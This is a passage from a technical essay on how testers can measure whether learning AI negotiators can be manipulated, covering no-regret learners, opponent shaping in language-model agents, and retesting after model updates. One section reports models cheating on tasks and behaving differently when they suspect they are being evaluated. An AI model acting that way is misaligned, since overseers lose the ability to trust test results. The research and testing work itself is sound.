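The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if *C* is zero, but not if *C* grows in proportion to *T*. The proof uses the fact that when the leader learns to tell two similar types apart reliably, a follower of one type can benefit from copying the other, because it then receives the incentives meant for that type.

Manipulation does not always harm the leader. In an example from Güçlü and colleagues, the leader's learning rule is biased, and the follower's manipulation reduces the leader's loss by partly cancelling the bias. A large enough manipulation budget makes the leader worse off again. The participant's deviation gain therefore does not measure the operator's loss.

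Another approach is to build truthfulness into the learned mechanism. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, train a neural network to decide which computing tasks or similar requests to accept. By design, reporting a higher value never makes acceptance less likely, and asking for more resources or time never makes it more likely. An accepted participant pays the lowest value it could have reported and still been accepted, so its own report does not affect its price. This protects against misreports to a given network. If the operator later retrained the network on the same participants' reports, those participants could again have a reason to misreport, in order to influence the next version.

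### Fees and suggested prices on a negotiation platform

*From Confounding to Learning* (2025) studies a platform that adjusts its fee while it learns about a strategic buyer's demand, as a ticket seller or a network of charging stations might. Sellers in this model commit to their offers before the platform and the buyer act, so they gain nothing by misreporting. In a negotiation, both sides can react to the fee and to each other, and the deal itself may reward misreporting. A tester therefore has to distinguish between the incentive to misreport that the deal creates and the incentive that changing terms create.

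In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer with a value of 0.9 splits the difference with a truthful seller and gains 0.0675 by bidding 0.6. If the platform also charges the buyer a fee for the following month, equal to a tenth of its bid, the best bid falls to about 0.53 and the gain rises to about 0.101. The tester can measure the effect of the fee rule by training one learner with the fee fixed and another with the rule running, then comparing their gains. Here the rule adds about 0.033.

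Suggested prices and default terms are harder to test than fees. A fee reduces the buyer's profit directly, but a suggested price affects it only if it changes what the other side offers or accepts, so a simulator must reproduce how the other side responds to suggestions.

The operator has its own records and can run experiments on users. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pal and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares testing reserve prices on a random selection of auctions with testing them on a random selection of bidders. Bidders are more likely to adapt if they face a reserve in every auction, so testing by bidder is better for detecting strategic behaviour. But it can distort revenue. If the exchange removes bidders below their reserve before choosing a winner, setting reserves for only some bidders can earn less than setting none. For a negotiation platform, the equivalent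 choice is whether to vary the terms by deal or by user.

An outside tester sees much less. It can usually record its own offers, the fees and suggestions it receives, and the deals it makes. It may not know how the platform updates its terms, which users it groups together, or what it shows the other side.

The tester could still adapt Deng and Lahaie's method. It would open many accounts, scale each account's early bids by a random factor, and then let the same frozen agent negotiate from all of them. The tester must reset the agent's memory before the later deals. Otherwise, the earlier bids could change how the agent behaves, and that change could look like an effect of the platform. If the platform treats all the accounts as one customer, they will receive the same terms and the test will detect no effect.

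Measuring the effect through profit could take thousands of accounts. Suppose the agent normally bids 0.6 in the example with the fee, the tester varies these bids by up to 20%, and profit on a later deal has a standard deviation of 0.25. The tester would need about 5,000 accounts, with one later deal each, before the fee's effect on profit was as large as the 95% margin of error. Comparing fees would reveal the same rule with a few accounts, because the fee does not depend on how the later negotiation goes. The tester should record every term the platform shows it, as well as its profits. A month of identical fees would still not rule out the possibility that the platform updates them once a quarter.

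## What if the other negotiators are learning too?

A counterparty that learns from its deals can respond to past offers, much as a platform's pricing rule does. A test that holds the counterparty's strategy fixed therefore misses anything a negotiator gains by influencing what the counterparty learns.

Suppose a buyer who values each item at 0.8 deals ten times with a seller whose costs are zero. In every round, the seller sets a price of either 0.4 or 0.6 and the buyer submits a sealed bid. They trade at the seller's price if the bid is at least that high. The seller then sees the bid. The seller charges 0.6 in the first round, and afterwards charges whichever price would have earned more in total against the bids so far.

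If the tester freezes the seller at either price, the bid affects whether the buyer trades but not what it pays, so truthful bidding is optimal and the deviation gain is zero. Against the real seller, a truthful buyer pays 0.6 every time and earns 2 over the ten rounds. A buyer who always bids 0.4 misses the first trade, but the seller calculates that a price of 0.4 would have sold the item and charges 0.4 from then on. The buyer earns 0.4 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 3.6. The deviation gain is therefore 1.6, but a test against either frozen seller would miss it.

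### Regret and the Stackelberg value

Researchers often judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the agent's actual total:

*regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)*

Here *aₜ* is the opponent's action in round *t*, *bₜ* is the agent's action, and *u* is the agent's payoff. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, so its average regret shrinks towards zero. This regret differs from the "IC regret" of the auction literature because it takes the opponent's actions as given. The seller in the example has a regret of only 0.4, for the one sale it missed. The calculation leaves out the higher prices that a truthful buyer would have paid.

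*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a strategic player, called the optimizer, can earn against a no-regret learner. In a test of an AI negotiator, the tester's best-response learner is the optimizer and the counterparty is the no-regret learner.

Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy. The strategy may be random, and the counterparty best-responds to it, breaking ties in the optimizer's favor. The Stackelberg value is never less than the optimizer's payoff in an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the pricing example, it is 0.4, which the buyer gets by committing to bid 0.4.

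Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer who knows the counterparty's payoffs can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly best for the counterparty. Every other response then gives the counterparty a payoff that is lower by at least some fixed amount, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses one shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the counterparty has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

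### How can an optimizer earn more than the Stackelberg value?

The optimizer can sometimes do better against mean-based learners, which favour whatever would have paid best so far. For these learners there is a small number *γ*, which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Whenever one action's total payoff trails another's by more than *γT*, the learner plays the trailing action with probability at most *γ*. The totals include what each action would have earned in rounds when the learner chose something else. Common versions of multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, are mean-based. Multiplicative weights plays each action with a probability proportional to

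*exp(η × total payoff so far)*

where *η* is the learning rate.

In an example from Deng and colleagues' paper, the optimizer chooses a row and the counterparty chooses a column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff, then the counterparty's. The payoff of 0.01 stands in for a small positive number, which is √*γ* in the paper.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
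| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer would benefit from playing Bottom against Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the counterparty's best response is Mid and the optimizer gets −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, no column gives it more than 0 on average. It can get 0 by always playing Top, since the counterparty then plays Left.

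Yet over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer can earn about 1 per round by playing Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. Suppose the counterparty always plays the column with the highest total so far, which is the simplest mean-based rule. The totals develop as follows:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Counterparty's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Left or Right |
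| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −494 | −1 | 0 | Right |

In the first half, the counterparty plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within a few rounds. Mid is now the best response, but its total is too low to catch up with Right until the end. So the counterparty plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each.

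No plan can earn much more against this counterparty. The optimizer earns 2 when it plays Bottom and the counterparty plays Right, but each such round raises Mid's total by 1, and the counterparty switches to Mid once that total passes zero. The optimizer can lower Mid's total without a loss only by playing Top while the counterparty plays Left, which earns nothing, so it needs one of these rounds before each round that earns 2.

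The plan also depends on when the game ends. If the optimizer kept playing Bottom for another 500 rounds, the counterparty would play Mid throughout, and the optimizer would lose about 1,000, wiping out everything it had earned.

### What would a test on a frozen counterparty report?

Suppose a tester copies the counterparty after round 400 and freezes it. The copy always plays Left, so a learner trained against it earns 0 from either row and the tester finds nothing to exploit. A copy frozen after round 750 always plays Right. A learner trained against that copy learns to play Bottom and earns 2 per round, twice what the optimizer can sustain over the whole game.

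The strategy from the second test is also dangerous to use. If the counterparty starts with no history, playing Bottom every time soon teaches it to play Mid, and the optimizer earns about −2 per round.

Testing more frozen copies does not necessarily help. If the counterparty's usual partners play Top, every copy plays Left and every test gives 0. A copy plays Right only if someone had already led the counterparty to play Right before it was copied.

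### Learners with no swap regret

Some learners do not fall for this plan. Swap regret measures how much an agent could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another throughout, such as playing Mid whenever it had played Right:

*swap regret = max over π of Σ [ u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ) ]*

Here *π* is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. As with ordinary regret, an agent has no swap regret if this total grows more slowly than *T*. In the example, the counterparty's ordinary regret is close to zero because no single column would have earned more than 0 overall. But its swap regret is about 495 because Mid would have earned 1 in each round when it played Right.

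Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimizer cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with no swap regret. This follows from grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the frequencies of the optimizer's actions form a mixed strategy. The learner's action must be nearly a best response to that strategy, or the learner would have earned substantially more by replacing it. The optimizer therefore earns about what it would get by committing to that strategy, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

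The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because exchanging the actions gains exactly as much as the two one-way replacements combined, and ordinary regret already covers both replacements. It also applies to any no-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most bargaining fits neither case, since it is not constant-sum and usually offers far more than two options.

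Having no swap regret protects a learner from an opponent that changes its strategy over time, but not from one that sticks to a fixed strategy. The seller in the pricing example would still end up charging 0.4 to a buyer who always bids 0.4. If the seller could also charge 0.1, a buyer who never bid more than 0.1 could push the price down to 0.1. A tester should therefore try fixed strategies as well as ones that change.

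### Adding the counterparty's learning to the state

If the counterparty's learning rule is fixed and known, the tester can restore stationarity by adding whatever the rule depends on to the state, as with a platform's pricing rule. For a mean-based learner, this is the total payoff for each action. Only the differences between totals matter, so a counterparty with three actions needs two numbers. The state should also include the number of rounds left, because the best time to switch strategies depends on it.

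Deng and colleagues use this idea to treat the optimizer's task as a control problem. The totals define a point in space, and each of the optimizer's actions moves the point in its own direction. The space divides into regions, one for each action the counterparty can take. The optimizer looks for the path that spends the most time in profitable regions. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the best path earns the most that any plan fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner.

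The episode must also be long enough for the counterparty to learn. Under multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.01, a lead of 20 in cumulative payoff makes one action only about 1.2 times as likely as another, while a lead of 500 makes it about 150 times as likely. If payoffs differ by 1 per round, the tester faces a counterparty that barely adapts during a 20-round episode.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained a language model in this way. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what an opponent learns. Advantage Alignment, which produced the retaliating agents in Trust-and-Split, is also an opponent-shaping method. Both players, the shaper and its opponent, were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and they played simple repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent updated its weights after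 every 20 rounds and treated the shaper as a fixed part of its environment. The shaper updated its weights only after 100 rounds, so its reward covered five of the opponent's updates.

In this setup, the state includes the opponent's weights. The shaper could not see them, but it could infer how the opponent was changing from its prompt, which contained the latest moves and a running count of earlier outcomes. When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 per round. The shaper instead led its opponent into outcomes that favoured the shaper, and it did the same in chicken and matching pennies.

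Matching pennies is a zero-sum game with two actions, so a no-regret opponent would have limited the shaper's long-run average to the value of the game. But 100 rounds may be too few for that limit to matter, and the opponent's training method was not guaranteed to have no regret. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, bound the short-run gains in zero-sum games. Against a learner using a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, an optimizer's total earnings can exceed the value of the game over the same rounds by at most log(*m*)/*η*, where *m* is the learner's number of actions and *η* is its learning rate. With two actions and a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 69, which is negligible per round over a million rounds but could be as much as 0.35 per round over 200.

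### Can the tester find the best strategy?

The best strategy against a learning counterparty can be hard to find even when its learning rule is known. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) consider an optimizer who knows both sides' payoffs and that the counterparty uses multiplicative weights with a given learning rate. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan for every such game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In the hard cases, an efficient algorithm's plan may fall short of the best one by a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts.

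The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through all the cities, and in this version every distance is 1 or 2. A nearly optimal plan against the counterparty would reveal a nearly shortest trip, which is already known to be hard to find. An earlier, weaker hardness result by Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis covered only a counterparty that always plays the action that would have done best so far, and a shortfall that could be as small as one round's payoff.

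These are worst-case results. The 2025 proof uses games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so it does not show that a game with three columns is hard. Researchers have found efficient strategies for several special cases, including some auctions and contracts. But for an arbitrary negotiation protocol, a tester cannot count on an efficient method that always finds the best strategy against a learning counterparty. Even a tester who knows everything about the counterparty may be unable to tell how far a best-response learner's earnings are from the best possible.

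An outside tester may not know the counterparty's payoffs or its learning rule. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that an optimizer in this position may be unable to reach even the Stackelberg value. They construct two games that look identical to the optimizer and differ only in the counterparty's payoffs. For any method the optimizer might use, some no-regret learner keeps it a fixed amount per round below that value in one of the two games. The no-regret condition allows a limited amount of regret, so the learner can choose some responses that hide its payoffs.

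More information can make steering possible again. For example, if the counterparty uses stochastic mirror ascent with known settings, the optimizer can work out the counterparty's payoffs. It can then steer the counterparty to the Stackelberg outcome, provided learning the payoffs takes only a vanishing share of the rounds. Zhang and colleagues show that an estimate of the payoffs is enough if the optimizer leaves a margin for error.

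A simulator of the counterparty can also shorten the search for a good commitment. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) note that against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal commitment can grow exponentially with the number of actions the optimizer has. They prove that for a large set of games and learners, an accurate simulator reduces this to a polynomial number. They also study predictions of the counterparty's payoffs that may be wrong. In general, no strategy can guarantee the optimizer nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and also guarantee no regret when it is bad.

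Unlike an outsider experimenting on a live agent, a developer testing its own negotiator can copy both the agent and its learning procedure. The copy serves as an accurate simulator that the developer can reset after every episode.

### Does the exploited learner lose?

An optimizer can gain without the counterparty losing. In *Mean-Based Algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) calculate the counterparty's regret in the example of Deng and colleagues. It grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the counterparty does about as well as it would have with any single column. They argue that mean-based learners are "predictable" but not necessarily "exploitable", and cite studies in which such a learner benefits along with the optimizer.

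The payoffs in this example support the argument. If the optimizer played Top throughout, the counterparty would earn 0.01 per round, or 10 over 1,000 rounds. Under the two-phase plan, the counterparty earns about 0, so it loses only about 10, while the optimizer gains about 990.

Low regret does not rule out serious harm in other games, though. In the pricing example, the seller earns 3.6 from the buyer who always bids 0.4, compared with 6 from a truthful buyer, yet the seller's regret is only 0.4. Durmann and Kleber describe a similar scheme, discovered by Braverman and colleagues in 2018, in repeated auctions. To teach a mean-based buyer to bid aggressively, a seller starts with low prices and then raises them. The seller can eventually take nearly all of the buyer's gains from trade, although the buyer has no regret in the technical sense. To measure harm, a tester should therefore compare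 the counterparty's earnings with what it would earn from a truthful partner. Other measures of regret take the opponent's reactions into account.

Being mean-based does not guarantee low regret either. Durmann and Kleber construct a mean-based learner that picks the worse of two alternating actions in nearly every round. They also prove that a version of Exp3, an algorithm that learns only from the payoffs of the actions it chooses, is both mean-based and no-regret.

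A negotiator's developer can choose its learning rule with strategic opponents in mind. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) treat this choice as a public commitment. Each rule has a "menu", the set of long-run outcomes an opponent can bring about against it. Among no-regret rules, those with no swap regret leave the opponent the fewest outcomes, and every other no-regret rule's menu includes those same outcomes. A smaller menu is not always better for the learner, because some of the excluded outcomes may benefit both sides. If the learner knows how likely each possible opponent is, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can efficiently construct the no-regret rule that earns it the most.

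### Several learning counterparties

Many negotiations involve more than two parties, and the guarantees for playing against a single learner do not directly extend to several. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 if they settle on matching options. One matching pair gives the optimizer 1 and the other gives it 0. The learners settle on the second pair in the first round and never have a reason to change, so the optimizer earns 0, even though its Stackelberg value is 1 assuming the learners play the equilibrium it prefers. The paper proves a weaker guarantee, based on what the optimizer can earn if the learners coordinate in the way worst for it.

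Several learners can also be easier to manipulate than one. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls learners non-manipulable if an opponent gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy over time, whatever its payoffs. This is equivalent to having no swap regret for a single no-regret learner, but not for two or more.

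In their example, an optimizer and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner is rewarded for matching the optimizer, and the optimizer is rewarded when the learners differ from each other. If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to choosing at random, so they differ about half the time. If it chooses at random with fixed odds, one number will usually be ahead by chance, and both learners will lean towards it. If each then picks that number with probability 0.6, for example, they differ only 48% of the time. Alternating therefore earns the optimizer more than any fixed strategy, even though neither learner has swap regret. The proof guarantees a gap of only about 0.00001 per round, but the gap does not vanish as the game goes on.

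Collina and colleagues also construct learning rules that are non-manipulable when all the learners use them. The learners need no shared source of randomness, but they must know one another's payoffs and compute an equilibrium of a new game in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient rules can work for all games unless equilibria are much easier to compute than researchers believe. Competing sellers on a real platform are unlikely to know one another's payoffs, so they probably could not use these rules without changes.

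### Which assumptions does a language-model negotiator meet?

A language model with fixed weights and no memory between deals does not learn from one deal to the next, so the ordinary test on a frozen agent is enough, as long as each episode covers a whole negotiation.

If the model keeps notes on past deals, its behaviour can change even though its weights do not. Its learning rule consists of the weights, the prompt and the procedure for writing the notes, and its internal state is the notes. A developer can meet the main condition for restoring stationarity by holding the rule fixed, including the notes in the state and running many deals in each episode. An outsider usually cannot read or reset the notes.

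Nothing in the design of such an agent guarantees that it is no-regret, mean-based or free of swap regret. The format of its notes may also affect how it behaves. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) examines agents that play a repeated routing game with different summaries of the past in their prompts. Some summaries list only the agent's own actions and others include everyone's, and some report payoffs while others report regret. A developer who changes how the agent summarises its deals may in effect give it a new learning rule, so the tester should repeat the test after such a change.

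*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that a model's play eventually comes close to a best response if the model updates its beliefs about its opponent as a Bayesian would and acts on them sensibly. The argument draws on evidence that language models learn roughly this way in stationary, repeated settings, and the paper's experiments had copies of a model play each other. An optimizer that plays Top for 500 rounds and then switches to Bottom is not stationary. An agent that expects the future to resemble the past could be misled by the switch, as a mean-based learner is.

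Developers may be able to train a model to have no swap regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) introduces a training objective for this purpose and proves that optimising it works in a small attention model, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. The proof does not show that a full-sized negotiator trained to close profitable deals would have no swap regret.

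Periodic retraining is harder to test. If the developer automatically retrains the agent on its recent deals, the rule for updating the agent is fixed and its state includes its weights. There are too many weights to give to a best-response learner directly, but the learner could infer their effects from the agent's past behaviour, as the shaper did. Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using a small model whose every action was a single token. A comparable test of a commercial negotiator would have to simulate thousands of full conversations and several rounds of retraining in every episode.

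Commercial retraining rarely follows a fixed rule. Developers change the base model, the prompt and the selection of training data, often for reasons unrelated to the deals. A tester cannot predict these changes from records of past negotiations. One customer's deals may be too small a part of the training data to influence the next version, but a large buyer, or many accounts under common control, could have a noticeable effect. A tester should therefore vary the share of the training data that comes from the optimizer.

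## How long does a test result stay valid, and what can be measured after that?

When a developer replaces a negotiator's base model or edits its prompt, no fixed learning rule connects the old agent to the new one, so adding a learner's state to the test does not help. Outsiders may not know about the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The mix of counterparties can also change, for example when a platform opens to a new group of sellers.

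An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Mentioning the test had little effect, but stating its purpose, correctly or incorrectly, had a large one. In a small, tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt called the task a benchmark. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how it changed the model's behaviour.

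*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. A test can therefore understate or overstate how manipulative an agent is. To check for either error, a tester can run the same frozen agent in two versions of a negotiation, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary business, and compare the deviation gains.

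### How fast can a result decay?

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a seller accepted an offer 70% of the time before an update and 69% of the time afterwards, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose a deal lasts at most *H* steps and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that an update shifts the distribution of the next state by at most *δ* in total variation, whatever the current state and action, and changes neither the starting conditions nor the reward for any given course of the deal.

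We can run one strategy against the old and new versions, coordinating the random draws so that the two deals match as often as possible. At each step, the deals diverge with probability at most *δ*, so the probability that they ever diverge is at most *Hδ*. Their rewards are equal if they never diverge and differ by at most 1 otherwise, so the strategy's average reward changes by at most *Hδ*.

Both values in the deviation gain, for the best strategy and for truthful play, can move by this much, possibly in opposite directions, so

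*|new gain − old gain| ≤ 2Hδ*

With *H* = 10 and *δ* = 0.01, the gain could change by 0.2, so a shift of one percentage point per step could in principle wipe out gains as large as the 1/12 and 7/48 in the two-round sales. A gain of 1/12 in a ten-step negotiation is certain to survive only while *δ* is below 1/240, or about 0.004. If weekly updates can each shift the agent by up to 0.001, the guarantee covers only four updates.

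This is a worst case, which requires the update to hurt truthful play and help the best deviation at nearly every step. Suppose instead that the new version has a 1% chance of walking away at each of ten steps, whatever the other side does, and that a failed negotiation earns nothing. Every strategy then keeps about 90% of its value. A gain of 0.2 falls to about 0.18, although the bound allows it to fall to zero.

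The bound is also of little use for free text. A new model that words every message differently can have a *δ* close to 1 even if it makes the same offers. The tester can leave the wording out of the state only if it affects neither side's later moves.

### Retesting after a change

Measuring the new values directly avoids the worst case. The simplest way is to run the learned strategy and the truthful one against the new version, which takes far less data than estimating *δ*. Measuring a single acceptance probability near one half to within 0.004 takes about 60,000 observations, and a negotiation has many such probabilities. Measuring a strategy's average reward to within 0.01 takes about 2,400 deals if individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25.

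Records of deals made since the change can sometimes replace new experiments. This works if the agent that made the deals chose its actions partly at random and recorded the odds. The value of another strategy *s* is then approximately

*average over logged deals of reward × w*

where the weight *w* multiplies together, for every step of the deal, the chance that *s* would have taken the recorded action divided by the chance that the logged agent took it.

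Suppose a buyer's agent bids 0.6 in a random tenth of its deals and 0.9 in the rest. To estimate the value of always bidding 0.6, the tester multiplies the profit on each deal at 0.6 by ten, counts every other deal as zero, and averages over all the deals. The average is correct because the deals at 0.6 are a random sample, and multiplying by ten makes up for the nine in ten counted as zero.

The longer the negotiation, the fewer logged deals match any given plan. If the logged agent chose between two equally likely options at each of ten steps, a fixed plan matches one deal in 1,024 on average, or about ten in a log of 10,000. The log contains no evidence about offers the agent never made.

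Retesting old strategies against an updated negotiator gives only a lower bound on the possible gain from manipulation, because an update that fixes one weakness may create another. The tester therefore also has to train a learner against the new version, perhaps starting from the old learned strategy.

Kaplan adds some checks for any comparison of a model before and after a change. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The tester then makes changes of known size to find the smallest shift the test can detect. For a negotiator, a known change might be an instruction to accept 2% or 5% more offers at random. If a later comparison finds no change, the tester reports how large a change it could have missed.

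Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice that was partly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers were no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer who shortens a negotiator's reasoning to save money may therefore expose a weakness that the original test missed. A single average score would also have hidden the change, because some traits were affected much more than others.

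### Testing against a varied population

A tester can prepare for a changing mix of counterparties by training the learner against many of them. In each episode, the learner faces an agent drawn at random from a population of frozen agents, which might include different models, prompts and past versions. The tester needs a copy of each agent, or enough access to bargain with it many times.

For example, suppose a buyer values an item at 0.9 and trades with sellers at the price halfway between its bid and their ask. Some sellers truthfully ask their cost, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and others always ask 0.8. The buyer cannot tell which kind it faces. The table gives the average gain over a truthful bid of 0.9.

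| Bid | Truthful sellers | Sellers who ask 0.8 | Mix with 90% truthful | Mix with 50% truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0675 | −0.05 | 0.056 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 | 0.0375 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.044 |

When 90% of sellers are truthful, the best response is to bid 0.6. If that share falls to half, the best response is to bid 0.8, and the deviation gain is 0.044, most of what it was before. A tester who remeasures only the 0.6 bid will find almost no gain.

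If the tester has separate results for each kind of seller, they can recalculate the average reward for any mix of them without running new deals. If the new mix is unknown, a bound on its total variation distance from the old mix still limits how much each strategy's average reward can change. This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps in a deal, because the counterparty is drawn only once per deal.

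The results also apply to a larger market if the tester chose the counterparties at random from it. Their precision depends on the number of counterparties as well as the number of deals, so a thousand deals with each of five sellers still sample only five sellers. The test provides no evidence about agents unlike any in the population, such as next year's models. A learner trained on the average may not learn to exploit a rare counterparty, even a very vulnerable one, so the tester should also train separate learners against some individual agents.

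### Counting how opponents would have reacted

A population of frozen agents does not cover a counterparty that adapts during a long relationship. Ordinary regret does not cover it either, because it takes the opponent's past actions as given. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose a measure called repeated policy regret. In terms of payoffs, it is

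*max over s of U(s, σ) − U(actual play, σ)*

where *U* is the expected total payoff over all rounds. Here *σ* is the opponents' strategies, meaning the rules by which they choose actions from the history so far. These rules stay fixed, but the opponents' actions change if the player acts differently. The measure is therefore a deviation gain for the whole relationship, with the agent's actual play in place of truthful play.

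In the earlier example of the seller who charges 0.4 or 0.6 depending on past bids, a truthful buyer has no ordinary regret, because no other bid would have earned more at the prices it faced. Its repeated policy regret is 1.6, which equals the full deviation gain.

Repeated policy regret can also be lower than ordinary regret. In Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. If both play tit-for-tat, they cooperate throughout. Each then has an ordinary regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against the other's recorded cooperation would have earned 1 every time. But if a player had actually defected, the other would have retaliated. The best a player can do against tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect,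 so each player's repeated policy regret is 0.4 in total, however long the game.

Calculating this regret requires knowing how the opponents would have responded to histories that never occurred, and a log of deals does not contain that information. The learning methods that Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues propose use the opponents' full strategies, which are revealed after each round. An outsider usually cannot obtain these.

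Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that a learner can make its average regret shrink to zero only if the alternative strategies in the comparison do not change too quickly and neither they nor the opponents have perfect memory. An opponent with perfect memory could punish one early move forever, and a learner that did not know to avoid that move could not undo the mistake. One of their methods therefore assumes that the influence of old events fades exponentially. If that influence halves every round, the probability of any action differs by at most about 0.1% between two histories that agree on the last nine rounds.

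They also give an efficient method for opponents whose strategies change slowly in total. For a given total amount of change, halving the target average regret multiplies the number of rounds the guarantee requires by sixteen. The method needs a separate entry for every possible recent history. Two traders with ten possible offers each can produce 100 combinations in one round and a million in three. Free-text conversations allow far more, so the method is impractical for them. A negotiator that keeps permanent notes on past deals may also break the assumption that its behavior depends only on recent history.

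### Choosing a strategy while the opponent learns from the trials

An outsider who tests strategies on a live agent has another problem, because each trial may teach the agent to defend itself. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries out strategies in practice games, then selects one or none for the next game. The aim is to find a strategy whose chance of winning is still above a target *q* after the opponent's last adjustment, while keeping the probability of selecting one that has fallen below *q* to at most *ε*.

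A rule that stops practice as soon as the results are good enough cannot reliably select a good strategy, because the opponent sees the same results. It can work out when practice will end and fix its weakness just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that the stopping time must depend on randomness that the opponent cannot observe. The chance of stopping and selecting a strategy after any particular game must also be at most *ε*, because the opponent might have chosen that moment to adapt. With *ε* = 0.05, the player therefore needs at least 19 possible stopping times to have a 95% chance of selecting a good strategy.

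The method keeps a running measure of the evidence that the strategy beats the target. The measure rises after wins and falls after losses. When a win would push it above a cap, the method adds the excess to a separate total that never falls. The player selects the strategy once this total reaches a secret threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1 before practice begins.

If the strategy's initial chance of winning is *q* + *Δ*, the number of practice games needed is proportional to

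*q(1 − q) / (εΔ²)*

Reducing *ε* from 5% to 1% therefore takes five times as many games. Against an opponent known not to adapt, the same reduction would take only about one and a half times as many. The margin *Δ* must also last long enough for the player to finish. With a target of 0.6, a margin of 0.05 and an *ε* of 5%, no method can guarantee success if each game can lower the chance of winning by more than about 0.0004.

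The method needs only the results of the practice games. These can be scores between 0 and 1 instead of wins and losses, so the method can also use the profit from a complete negotiation. The guarantee against bad selections assumes that repairs last, meaning that a strategy that has fallen below the target stays below it while the player keeps using it. This assumption fails if the counterparty becomes careless again or a new version reopens an old weakness. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the next game.

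More practice rounds against an opponent that learns can make the result worse. Lyu and Xu ran simulations starting from 21 recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between people and a bot that learns players' habits. With a target of 55%, their method selected a strategy that still met the target in 8.8% of runs when it had up to 80 more rounds, but in only 1.6% when it had up to 200. The longer budget led to a first screening of 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn the strategy.

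### Regret audits from transaction logs

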